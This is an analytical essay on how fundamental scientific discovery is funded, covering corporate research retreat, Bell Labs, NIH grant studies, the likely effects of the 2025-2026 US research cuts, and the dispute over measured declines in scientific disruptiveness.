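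This is still some of the best evidence that private firms avoid long projects, because the blood cancer comparison rules out many other explanations. But a drug in a clinical trial is already years past the basic research that led to it, and companies have even less reason to pay for that research.

### Pressure from shareholders

Critics often blame the stock market when firms avoid research with a long payback. IBM scientists won the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics for the scanning tunneling microscope, which can image single atoms. Ralph Gomory, IBM's former research director, told Arora and colleagues that the company played down the discovery to investors because it feared its share price would drop.

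On average, investors hold shares for much less time than they used to. The number of shares traded in a year on the New York Stock Exchange rose from 12 percent of the total in 1960 to 73 percent in 1987. Across US exchanges the figure was 300 percent by 2010, or an average holding period of four months. That average is a poor guide to how long the typical owner holds shares, because a few fast traders can generate most of the volume while pension funds hold their shares for decades.

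Managers admit they would act on this pressure. In a survey of about 400 financial executives published in 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal found that about 80 percent would cut spending on things such as R&D, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. But some of these cuts may only delay a purchase by a few months, so the survey doesn't show that firms abandon ten-year projects.

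In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so but withdrew. Companies that withdraw may be weaker to begin with, so he used stock market swings just after each filing, which affected whether a company went ahead but had little to do with the quality of its research. Going public reduced the quality of a company's own inventions, measured by later citations to its patents, and some of its best inventors left. The companies also bought more inventions from others. Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern among large companies. It is hard to say whether this pattern reflects impatience or a sensible choice to buy rather than invent.

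The finance economist Steven Kaplan doubts that companies are too short-sighted. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he points out that critics have made the same complaint since about 1980. If companies had been sacrificing their future for that long, he argues, their profits should have suffered by then, but profits were close to record levels as a share of the economy. Private equity and venture capital investors should also have made extraordinary returns from the good long-term projects that public companies turned down, and on the whole they had not. The stock market also put high values on companies whose profits lay far in the future.

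Kaplan's argument is persuasive as a defense of managers, but it has little bearing on basic research, because a company will become more profitable if it stops paying for discoveries that mostly help its competitors. Arora and colleagues likewise think managers were responding correctly to what investors valued, and call the evidence for short-termism "hardly conclusive." If they are right, more patient shareholders would not bring back much of the lost research, because the problem is that the benefits go mostly to competitors, not that they take a long time to arrive.

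### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, is the usual counterexample to the idea that companies won't pay for fundamental science. It employed several future Nobel laureates, and in 1964 two of its radio astronomers accidentally discovered the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. But AT&T was in a rare position because it held a monopoly on most American telephone service, and regulators let it recover research costs through the rates its customers paid.

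AT&T could also use anything that improved its network. Its equipment relied on bulky vacuum tubes that burned out and on slow mechanical switches. Managers hoped that research on semiconductors, materials that conduct electricity under some conditions, would produce a replacement. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor at AT&T in December 1947, and their colleague William Shockley soon designed a more practical version.

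Making the transistor a commercial success took metallurgy and crystal growing as well as physics. According to Arora and Belenzon, Bell Labs' metallurgists had learned to purify semiconductors while making parts for wartime radar, and they later reduced the impurities in germanium to one part in 10 billion. Others at Bell Labs found ways to grow the crystals needed for the devices. A university could have had the physicists, but probably not all of these other specialists and a telephone company ready to buy their invention.

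In a 1956 antitrust settlement, the government kept AT&T out of most businesses other than telecommunications and made it license its nearly 8,000 existing patents without royalties. Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that other companies then built substantially more on these patents, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. Much of the value of Bell Labs therefore came from inventions that AT&T had to license for free.

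A second antitrust case ended the monopoly. In January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, and competition in long-distance service grew. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Watzinger and Schnitzer found that US patenting in telecommunications, one measure of invention, then rose by about 19 percent, mainly because of companies outside the old Bell System.

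Fundamental science at Bell Labs fared less well. In 1996, AT&T placed most of the laboratory in a new equipment company, Lucent, which had to compete for customers and could not add research costs to everyone's telephone bill. Lucent later merged with the French company Alcatel, and the combined firm withdrew from basic physics research in 2008. More patents alone cannot make up for this loss, because patent counts do not capture discoveries such as Bell Labs' detection of radiation from the Big Bang.

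Some other large laboratories had similar problems even though their parent companies weren't broken up. In the 1970s, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) developed the graphical user interface, which replaced typed commands with windows and icons. Xerox sold copiers, and Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from the idea. Xerox turned PARC into a separate company in 2002. DuPont's chemists had once published more in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. The company published 749 papers in 1994 and 245 in 2015. In 2016 it merged its central research organization into its engineering division.

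Companies that still dominate a market can afford laboratories like these, and some technology companies have built them for AI. Telephone companies no longer do much of this work. According to NCSES, the US telecommunications industry spent $228 million of its own money on basic research in 2023, while food manufacturers spent $342 million.

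## How far discovery depends on public money

Public agencies try to fund able scientists in promising fields. Those scientists would probably make more discoveries than others even if the money made no difference, so a correlation between funding and discovery is weak evidence that one causes the other. To test premise 3, that breakthroughs depend on public funding, economists look for cases in which researchers gained or lost money for reasons unrelated to the promise of their work.

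Advocates of public research funding tend to count the new drugs linked to it. Ginexi (2026), in *Ginexi Written Testimony*, told the House Oversight Committee that NIH-supported work contributed to 354 of the 356 new drugs approved in the United States between 2010 and 2019, and that cutting the money would end the supply of new drugs, not just slow it. But NIH pays for so much biology that a drug with no connection to it would be surprising. The count also doesn't measure how many of these drugs companies would have developed without that funding, perhaps a few years later.

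*Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of research on NIH, describes a comparison over time of NIH funding for seven classes of medicine with drug companies' own research spending. The two tended to rise together, but this doesn't establish that public funding led companies to spend more, because a scientific advance in one class could have attracted both.

### Fields that got lucky at NIH

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found a nearly random element in NIH's funding rules. Committees organized by scientific topic scored the proposals, but institutes organized mostly by disease paid for them. Each institute ranked its proposals by how well they had placed within the committees that scored them, then funded them in order until its money ran out.

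In the economists' illustration, the National Cancer Institute has ten proposals close to its funding cut-off, each asking for $2 million. Five are about how cells signal to each other and five are about the physiology of tumors. If chance decided which proposals won, each topic would receive $5 million on average. Suppose both groups have the same average score, but two of the cell-signaling proposals and three of the tumor proposals win. Tumor physiology then has a windfall of $1 million, and cell signaling is $1 million short.

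Azoulay and colleagues calculated such windfalls from the 25 proposals on either side of each cut-off, using grants from 1980 to 2005. They then checked whether companies later took out more patents in the areas that received windfalls. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more private-sector patents, or about one for every two or three grants.

The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from about zero to more than five patents. A less strict method, which compares areas without relying on windfalls, gives 3.2 patents and a narrower interval. *Federal Investment in Science Fuels America's Global Leadership* (2026), a leaflet from the Association of American Universities, gives the figure as three and omits the uncertainty.

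The economists also tested whether public money crowds out private research by counting every company patent that drew on similar science, whether or not it cited NIH-funded work. The total rose by 2.7 patents, slightly more than the 2.3 extra patents that cited NIH-funded papers. It would have stayed the same if public money had only displaced private research. Companies also did not seem to pull research out of other areas. This is evidence against Terence Kealey's claim that public funding displaces more private funding than it adds, although the margin of error allows for some displacement and the test counted patents, not spending.

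More than half of the extra patents concerned diseases other than the one NIH had meant the money for, the kind of spillover Arrow and Nelson described. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports that Danielle Li, Azoulay and Sampat had also found basic grants about as likely as applied ones to contribute to private patents. But very few patents represent a breakthrough. It took about $130 million of extra funding to produce one more patent on a drug that reached late-stage trials or approval.

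Individual scientists seem to depend less on any one grant. In 2011 the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared researchers who narrowly won an NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one. Winning added only about one publication over five years, or 7 percent, probably because many who missed out found money elsewhere. Finding other money would be much harder if several agencies cut their grants at once.

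### Drugs that cite the grants a smaller NIH would have refused

In 2025 Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Matt Clancy, an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated what would have been lost if NIH had been 40 percent smaller, about the size of the cut the White House had proposed. They took the grants NIH made from 1980 to 2007, labeled the 40 percent with the worst review scores "at risk," and searched for those grants in the patents of 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023. The counts below come from Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

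| What the drug's patents contain | Drugs | Share of 557 |
|---|---|---|
| A citation to any NIH-funded paper | 331 | 59% |
| A citation to a paper from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51% |
| At least a quarter of citations to at-risk research | 65 | 12% |
| A direct acknowledgment of NIH funding | 40 | 7% |
| A direct acknowledgment of an at-risk grant | 14 | 3% |

The 51 percent figure attracted the most attention, but it is a poor estimate of how many drugs would have been lost. Patents cite many papers. If a patent cites four NIH-funded papers, and each has a 40 percent chance of coming from an at-risk grant, the chance of at least one such citation is

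1 − 0.6⁴ = 87 percent

Among the 331 drugs whose patents cite any NIH-funded paper, 86 percent have patents that cite a paper whose grant would have been lost if NIH had cut 40 percent of its grants. The result would have been similar if NIH had chosen those grants at random.

The 12 percent figure is more useful, although the threshold of a quarter is arbitrary, and it is closer to what the windfall study implies. In that study, a 10 percent change in an area's funding changed related private patenting by about 4 percent, so a 40 percent cut would reduce it by about 17 percent. This extrapolates well beyond the small windfalls in the study, but losing between a tenth and a fifth of new drugs is more plausible than losing half.

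The true loss could still be larger. The study covers only small-molecule drugs, not vaccines, gene therapies or medical devices. It also misses discoveries that reached a drug through several intermediate steps. Good Science Project, a group that campaigns for better research funding, gives the example of the first sickle cell treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The treatment's patents don't cite Francisco Mojica's research from the early 1990s, which led to CRISPR. A smaller NIH would also have trained fewer scientists. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* notes that Azoulay and Sampat have received NIH funding.

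### What happens when a field loses its money

Scientific papers are a closer measure of fundamental discovery than patents or drugs, and Babina, He and colleagues also measured papers in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*. They followed researchers at 22 US universities between 2001 and 2017 and looked for sudden, temporary falls of at least 40 percent in federal funding for a researcher's narrow field. An individual scientist has little control over such a fall, so the economists could compare what people did before and after it to estimate its effect.

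After a cut in public funding, researchers published less and founded fewer high-tech companies. The lost papers tended to be of higher quality. But researchers also took out more patents, so a government that looked only at patents would conclude that the cut had helped.

*The Color of Money*, an earlier paper by the same group, suggests why. It found that when the federal share of a researcher's funding fell, the private share rose. Researchers with more private funding were more likely to patent and to join an established company, and less likely to stay in academia. The economists think this is because private funders want to own the results.

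So private money partly replaces lost public money, as proponents of crowding out expect. But it pays for different work, much of it less open to other scientists. The finding also concerns shares of funding, and the private share can rise without any new private money if total funding shrinks. The cuts in the later study were temporary and limited to narrow fields, so some researchers could probably get funding from a neighboring field. A broad, lasting cut might do more damage.

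*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) studies a large cut in US defense funding for universities. After World War II, the Defense Department became the most important funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering. Under political pressure, its support fell by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Universities ended up with fewer scientists, produced fewer PhDs and published less research. Early-career scientists with defense funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry.

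Some of those who left patented more. But the total number of inventions that drew on science seems to have declined in the affected technologies, and the American lead in those fields shrank. Patents on science-based military technology rose at first and fell over the long run, so the policy might have looked like a success after five years.

Federally funded university research still grew over this period, so other agencies more than replaced the lost defense money overall, but evidently not for the people and fields that had relied on it. The space program, which employed many of the same kinds of scientists, was shrinking in the same years, so the defense cuts may not explain the whole effect. Even so, this is the best historical evidence of what a lasting cut does to science, as opposed to patents or drugs.

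### Wartime research and the wider economy

Bush's wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development provides a test of what happens when public funding rises. Its contracts added a great deal of money very quickly, and military need largely decided which technologies received it. Daniel Gross and Sampat found that, relative to prewar levels, US patenting was more than 50 percent higher than in Britain or France by 1970, according to Axios' *The long-term gains of Big Science* (2020).

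Britain and France suffered far more damage in the war, so the comparison may overstate the effect of the research. The office also paid mainly for quick solutions to particular problems, such as how to mass-produce penicillin. According to Sampat, an NIH official wrote in 1946 that the war had often forced scientists to sacrifice fundamental research to reach specific goals quickly. Bush argued that wartime inventions had relied on prewar basic research. The results therefore show that public money can build up whole industries, but not that it produces more fundamental discoveries.

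Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan measured spillovers from the Department of Energy's research grants to small companies. Some states add their own money to these federal grants, so similar companies received different amounts depending on where they were. For every patent the grants produced, other inventors produced three more, according to Legal Planet's *How Trump's War on Research Hurts America* (2025). A company that paid for this research itself would have held only one of the four patents. But the grants supported new technology at small businesses rather than basic research, which could have larger or smaller spillovers.

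In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied the whole American economy. They classified every significant postwar change in research appropriations at five large federal agencies to isolate those Congress made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. Increases in nondefense research raised business productivity in the long run. The implied return is 140 to 210 percent, so each extra dollar's worth of accumulated public research adds $1.40 to $2.10 to the economy every year.

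There are reasons to be careful with these enormous returns. Congress has made few large changes to research funding since the war, and many other things affect productivity in the years before research pays off. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 150 to 300 percent, according to ITIF's *Public Investments Nondefense R&D Rates of Return Between 150 to 300 Percent* (2024), so the results are sensitive to the details of the method. The estimate also covers all nondefense R&D, and productivity can grow through small improvements as well as breakthroughs. Even if the returns are only half as large, the government has still been spending too little.

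Defense research had no significant effect on productivity. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, links this to the public often having to wait for the results. The finding is awkward for the White House, which wants to raise defense R&D while cutting NSF. But defense money can matter a great deal for science when it goes to universities, as it did in the 1970s. Most of the Defense Department's R&D money for outside organizations now goes to companies. In 2024 it committed $56 billion to businesses and $5 billion to universities, according to the National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026).

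Supporters of research funding have also used simulations to estimate the economic cost of cuts. The Science Coalition's *What's at Stake* (2025) cites an American University estimate that cutting federal R&D by 25 percent would leave the economy 3.8 percent smaller after 25 to 30 years, and a 50 percent cut would leave it 7.6 percent smaller. The second loss is exactly twice the first, which suggests that the model treats every dollar of research as equally productive. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate for a moderate cut could be far off.

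### What a 20 percent cut would remove

A 20 percent cut in federal spending on basic research, far more than Congress has agreed to so far, would remove about $11.8 billion a year, or 8 percent of all US spending on basic research. This estimate assumes federal spending of $59 billion, the midpoint of a 2024 range of $58 billion to $60 billion based on published shares.

Companies paid for about $49 billion of basic research that year, so they would have to raise their spending by

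11.8 / 49 = 24 percent

to fill the gap. Going by SSTI's figures for 2000 to 2021, business funding for basic research grew by about 6 percent a year after inflation. At that rate a 24 percent increase would take between three and four years. But most of that growth would presumably have happened without the cut, so it wouldn't replace anything. Companies would have to add $11.8 billion a year on top of what they already planned to spend, and nothing in the studies of crowding out suggests that they would.

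The effect on discovery depends on which projects disappear. A simple formula for the share of US discoveries lost is

L = 0.40 × 0.20 × q × (1 − r)

Here 0.40 is the federal share of basic research, 0.20 is the size of the cut, q is the number of discoveries per dollar in the canceled projects relative to the average, and r is the fraction of the work that other funders replace. The formula assumes that federal and other basic research are equally productive on average.

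| Projects that lose their money | q | Loss if nobody replaces them | Loss if others replace half |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest, correctly identified | 0.25 | 2% | 1% |
| A typical mix | 1 | 8% | 4% |
| Unusually promising ones | 1.5 | 12% | 6% |

Reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones to some extent. The strongest evidence, according to Sampat, is a 2015 study by Li and Leila Agha, which found that NIH grants with better review scores produced more publications, highly cited papers and patents. That would put q below 1 if agencies cut the lowest-scoring projects first. But another group reanalyzed the data and found that scores predicted much less among the top proposals, which are the only ones funded when money is tight. Azoulay and colleagues found no significant relationship between rank and results among 8,704 funded grants close to the cut-off.

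The study of a smaller NIH allows a rough estimate of q. At-risk grants made up 40 percent of the total, and patents for 14 of the 40 drugs with direct links, or 35 percent, acknowledged one. The at-risk grants were therefore nearly as productive as the average grant, which puts q at about 0.9. Fourteen drugs is a tiny sample, and drugs are not fundamental discoveries, but Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* also reports no evidence that the work linked to at-risk grants was of lower quality. With q at 0.9, a 20 percent cut to the grants with the worst review scores would reduce US discoveries by about 7 percent, before any replacement. The reduction in the world's discoveries would be a smaller percentage.

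The cuts of 2025 and 2026 often didn't follow review scores. The administration canceled grants because of their subject, and NSF took money from whole disciplines. A cut to an entire field removes its best projects along with its worst, so having weak projects to cut does little to protect the strong ones.

### Why losing young researchers costs more

The formula covers a single year, so it leaves out the later losses when people leave science. Suppose 20 researchers each average one notable discovery every ten years, and an agency stops funding them for two years. If all 20 are established scientists who resume their work afterwards, science loses four discoveries. If they are newcomers who leave for good and aren't replaced, science loses 60 discoveries over 30-year careers. Even if the restored funding attracts equally good replacements for three quarters of them, the loss is 15, almost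 four times the loss with established scientists.

Some evidence suggests that young researchers are sensitive to funding. Sampat reports that Jacob and Lefgren, who studied NIH fellowships for scientists who had just finished their doctorates, found that winning one increased both their publications and their chance of remaining active researchers. The departure of young defense-funded scientists from universities in the 1970s also suggests this sensitivity. Those who went into industry could still make discoveries, but they had less freedom to choose their problems or publish their results.

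An agency can avoid much of this harm by protecting its youngest applicants, as NIH says it has done with a record number of early-career grants. But the money must then come from established researchers, some of whom employ and train the younger ones.

### When the cuts of 2025 and 2026 would show

Azoulay and colleagues measured how long NIH research took to become useful to inventors. Of the grants NIH awarded between 1980 and 1985, only 20 percent had led to research that a patent cited within ten years. For grants from the early 1990s, the figure was close to 40 percent. After about 15 years, patents had cited research from more than 60 percent of grants in allergy and infectious diseases, but only 20 percent of those in mental health. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5 percent of all grants had contributed to a patent on an approved drug.

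Federal agencies supported two of the scientists behind the lithium-ion battery for more than 30 years, according to Brookings' *The end of the endless frontier*. MRI took about as long to reach a serious market.

If the lags are similar now, the drop in grants in 2025 and 2026 would begin to reduce the number of scientific papers within a few years. Much of the effect on patents would come after 2035, and on new drugs after 2045. AI could shorten some of these delays, though patients in clinical trials would still need time to respond to a drug. Companies will keep launching products based on research from the 1990s and 2000s, so even a record number of new drug approvals in 2030 would not show whether the cuts did harm.

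The long delay also makes the harm easy to blame on something else. A fall in drug approvals in 2045 would have many possible causes, and few voters would connect it with a decision made 20 years earlier. A politician who cuts research funding today saves money at once and will probably have left office before the harm appears.

Because of these lags, no study can yet measure how the current cuts have affected discovery. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Declines in research funding and science ecosystem fragility*, instead simulated the effect on cancer research. They mapped collaborations on grants, clinical trials, papers, inventions and patents among 233 countries and territories, and estimated how easily information could travel between them. They then reduced all American activity in the model by 40 percent. To restore the network, the European Union would have to increase its activity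 by 123 percent, or Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa would have to increase theirs by 354 percent.

The simulation shows how many connections between other countries run through the United States, but it exaggerates the immediate danger because it uses the cut that the White House proposed for 2026, which Congress refused. A network's efficiency also isn't the same as its productivity, since two laboratories that never work together can each make a discovery.

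So far, the best evidence about the current cuts concerns researchers and their plans. In Times Higher Education's *'Chilling effect' of Trump science cuts* (2026), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, said that leading American researchers were considering more stable sources of money abroad for their long-term work, even though Congress had rejected the first round of cuts. Jonathan Cole of Columbia University described a chilling effect on the hiring of new faculty and feared that young people would turn away from research. He saw no "brain drain yet," although a number of top researchers had left.

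## Whether fundamental discovery is already slowing

Some researchers think science had been slowing for decades before the cuts of 2025 and 2026. Two studies did much to spread this view. One, published in *Nature* in 2023, used citations to measure how often new work displaces old work. According to The Economist, its findings came up in congressional hearings and White House speeches. The other compared the pace of technological progress with the number of researchers behind it. Both have critics, and neither counts breakthroughs directly.

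### How the CD index works

The *Nature* study used the CD index, short for consolidation and disruption, which scores a paper by how later papers cite it. If a paper sends its field in a new direction, later authors should cite it and stop citing the work it built on. If it extends that work, they should go on citing both. The usual version looks at papers from the next five years and sorts them into three groups:

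CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The score runs from −1 to 1. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. It replaced earlier proposals, such as Linus Pauling's triple helix, so later authors had little reason to cite them. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on a method for calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because papers that used the method also kept citing the theorems behind it. Both papers won Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper was unimportant.

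For the 2023 study, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Patent scores fell by 79 to 92 percent from 1980 to 2010, depending on the field. Most of the decline came early in each period. In titles, verbs such as "make" and "determine" gave way to "improve" and "use". The researchers attributed the decline partly to scientists drawing on a narrower range of earlier work.

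They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed nearly constant. The average fell because the total grew so much. If 100 of 1,000 papers are highly disruptive in one decade and 100 of 10,000 in a later one, their share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, though their number is unchanged. So even if the original study is entirely right, it shows that a much bigger research system produces about the same number of breakthroughs, not that breakthroughs have become rarer in absolute terms.

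### Papers whose references went missing

The index has a weakness that affects old papers most. If a paper has no references, or its references are missing from the database, B and R are both zero and the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In the example above, if the references were missing, all eight citing papers would fall into the first group and the score would rise from 0.4 to 1.

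In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 in the data. A bug in the plotting software had kept them out of two of the original study's charts, but they still counted toward the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They then checked the original documents for a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as citing nothing, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

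Errors like these can produce a steep decline without any change in science. Suppose papers with complete records always average 0.05. If the database is missing the references for 40 percent of one year's papers, that year's average is 0.43. If it is missing them for only 2 percent of a later year's papers, the average is 0.07.

*Nature* published the critique on August 12, 2026, almost three years after the critics submitted it. Its new title was more cautious, with the claim that such errors "can partially drive" the measured decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, said in a statement from his university, VUB in Brussels, that correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline. He added that the result doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking.

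The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk, had already answered the first version of the critique in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They used the critics' own statistical model, which allows for papers without references, and found that the average disruptiveness score still fell by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents. They repeated the argument in *Nature* on the day the critique was published.

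Park and colleagues also objected to the critics' sample. The 100 papers came from SciSciNet, a free database, while the main results of the 2023 study came from Web of Science, a subscription database. Park and colleagues found 48 of the 100 papers in Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says that one in five works in the critics' data is an editorial, obituary, book review or other non-research item, which may really cite nothing.

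These objections weaken the sample of 100 as evidence about the original data, but the critique doesn't rely on that sample alone. Holst and colleagues also removed the 972,161 papers from a reconstruction of the Web of Science data, and the decline nearly vanished there too. Funk told The Economist that Holst and colleagues had done the reconstruction improperly. Removing every work with a score of 1 also removes some that deserve the score. Several founding patents in biotechnology, including one on monoclonal antibodies, cite no earlier patents, and Park and colleagues say this is because the inventions were so new.

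Both sides shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number that each paper made and received, but neither test settles what caused the decline. Holst and colleagues found that average scores fell in the shuffled data almost exactly as they did in the real data, so the decline could come from the way databases record citations rather than from scientists' choices. Park and colleagues replied that the two trends look alike because shuffling leaves R almost unchanged. When they dropped R from the formula, the scores fell in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data. But when citations are random, hardly any later paper cites both a paper and its references, so the shuffled score stays close to 1 whatever the real trend.

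Park and colleagues note that the remaining fall of 0.082 is about as large as the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). This comparison makes the fall sound enormous, but it also shows that the index is poor at identifying great discoveries, since even Nobel-winning papers score only slightly above the middle of the scale.

### Old patents and longer reference lists

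The 2023 study's patent results have a separate problem because the patent data begin in 1976, when machine-readable records became available, and the study excluded citations to anything older. The data therefore omit most of the patents cited by a patent issued in 1980, but only a minority of those cited by one issued in 2005.

Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2026), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, find that missing citations account for 88 percent of the fall in patents' average disruptiveness score between 1980 and 2010. For example, the original data omits all 13 citations from a 1980 patent, which are to patents from between 1958 and 1974, while it includes all 11 from a 2003 patent. Restoring the missing citations lowers the 1980 average from 0.39 to 0.09 but leaves the 2010 average at 0.05. Macher and colleagues also added citations to patent applications, which the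 United States began publishing before approval under a 1999 law. They then found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980, especially after 2008.

This correction also casts doubt on the 0.155 decline for patents in Park and colleagues' reply. The reply allows for patents with no recorded references, but a patent that has lost ten references and kept two will still score too high. Such patents are most common in the early years.

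*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) raises a problem that would remain even in a perfect database. Authors now list more references than they used to. The longer a paper's list, the more likely later papers are to cite something on it, which pulls the score toward zero. Suppose the paper in the first example had a much longer list, so that the three groups contained 5, 3 and 12 papers instead of 6, 2 and 2. Its score would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, though its effect on the field might be the same.

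After allowing for this, Petersen and colleagues concluded that the trend between 1995 and 2015 was no bigger than noise. According to The Economist, they found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park's team objects that the steepest falls came before 1995. It also points out that Petersen and colleagues left out papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations, which may include some of the most disruptive work. The 2023 study had already adjusted for longer reference lists in several ways and still found a decline.

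The table compares the falls in the average score under the different methods.

| Works | Method | Fall in average CD score |
|---|---|---|
| Social science papers, 1945–2010 | Original study | 0.48 |
| Physical science papers, 1945–2010 | Original study | 0.36 |
| All papers, 1945–2010 | Allowing for works without references | 0.082 |
| Patents, 1980–2010 | Original method | 0.34 |
| Patents, 1980–2010 | Allowing for works without references | 0.155 |
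| Patents, 1980–2010 | Older citations restored | 0.04 |

The adjusted figures come from models that also allow for other changes, so the comparison is rough. Still, both sides could be largely right. The fall that Park and colleagues defend for papers is statistically solid, but it is only between a sixth and a quarter of the falls they first reported for the social and physical sciences. For patents, the decline since 1980 is close to zero. The average disruptiveness of papers probably fell modestly, mostly before 1980, rather than collapsing as headlines suggested.

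### 105 studies, and who counted them

Park, Leahey and Funk also argue that too many other studies have found a decline for their result to be an error. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote with two others, lists 105 studies with evidence on the trend, and the large majority report a decline. The five authors started from the works that cite four well-known papers, two of which Funk co-wrote, and added others by hand.

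Many of the more than 100 studies that INSEAD describes as independent are not very independent. The inventory includes the 2023 study's authors replying to their critics. Twenty of the studies use the Microsoft Academic Graph database, and seven use SciSciNet, which derives from it and which Park and colleagues criticize for its missing references. If a fault in the database caused the measured decline, studies that share the database could all repeat the error.

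Evidence that doesn't rely on citations is more useful. Bowen and colleagues analyzed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Other studies in the inventory report declines in the originality of car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. Wu and colleagues take these as a sign that faulty citation data can't explain the decline. But early items in any collection may look disruptive simply because they have few predecessors to resemble. A decline in the originality of woodblock prints is also weak evidence about what has happened in physics.

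The inventory also includes findings that disruptiveness rose in fetal surgery, in AI research after 2014, and in economics papers that use machine learning after 2010. Li and colleagues studied 41 million papers and, like the 2023 study, found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed stable. The share of papers with a disruptiveness score above zero fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020. But the number of such papers must have risen, because the total number of papers grew far more than two-and-a-half-fold.

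It is also unclear whether disruption is the right thing to count. According to the blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), Jens Newig and 13 co-authors argue that a high disruption score in the social sciences usually doesn't mean a breakthrough. A paper can score high by renaming an old idea or leaving out earlier work. A good review article can too, if later authors cite it instead of the studies it covers. In the 2023 data, the social sciences scored highest of all fields, which Newig and colleagues attribute to fragmentation rather than more discoveries. They ran no new analysis, so it remains unknown how often papers score high for these reasons. The post also mentions a survey of 761 major breakthroughs, which found that virtually all of them built cumulatively on earlier work. If so, disruption could decline without any decline in breakthroughs.

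### The economists' measure

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, avoided citations and looked at what research achieves. They started from a simple relationship:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If a technology keeps improving at the same percentage rate while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. The economists calculated the number of "effective" researchers by dividing research spending by what a scientist earns, rather than counting people. An industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, the same as one that spends $80 million when they earn $80,000.

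The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, about 35 percent a year, held steady from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers working on chips grew 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, a loss of nearly 7 percent a year.

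Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in agriculture. Yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on threats to science, reports that research productivity across the US economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5 percent a year, which halves it every 13 years. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, reports that companies in China and Germany also need more and more research to keep growing at the same rate.

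Technology has still advanced. Chips improved as fast in 2014 as in 1971 because the industry kept adding researchers. Clancy points out that extra research spending has made up for at least part of the fall in productivity.

### What counts as an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on how an idea is assumed to improve a chip. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea improves it by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the same data show research productivity rising, not falling. Chips were gaining about 1.16 million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, so by this measure productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

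Corn is a less extreme case. According to Clancy, US yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. As yields grew from about 100 bushels per acre to about 150, the annual gain fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues would call this a decline in research productivity, even though farmers gained about the same number of bushels per acre each year.

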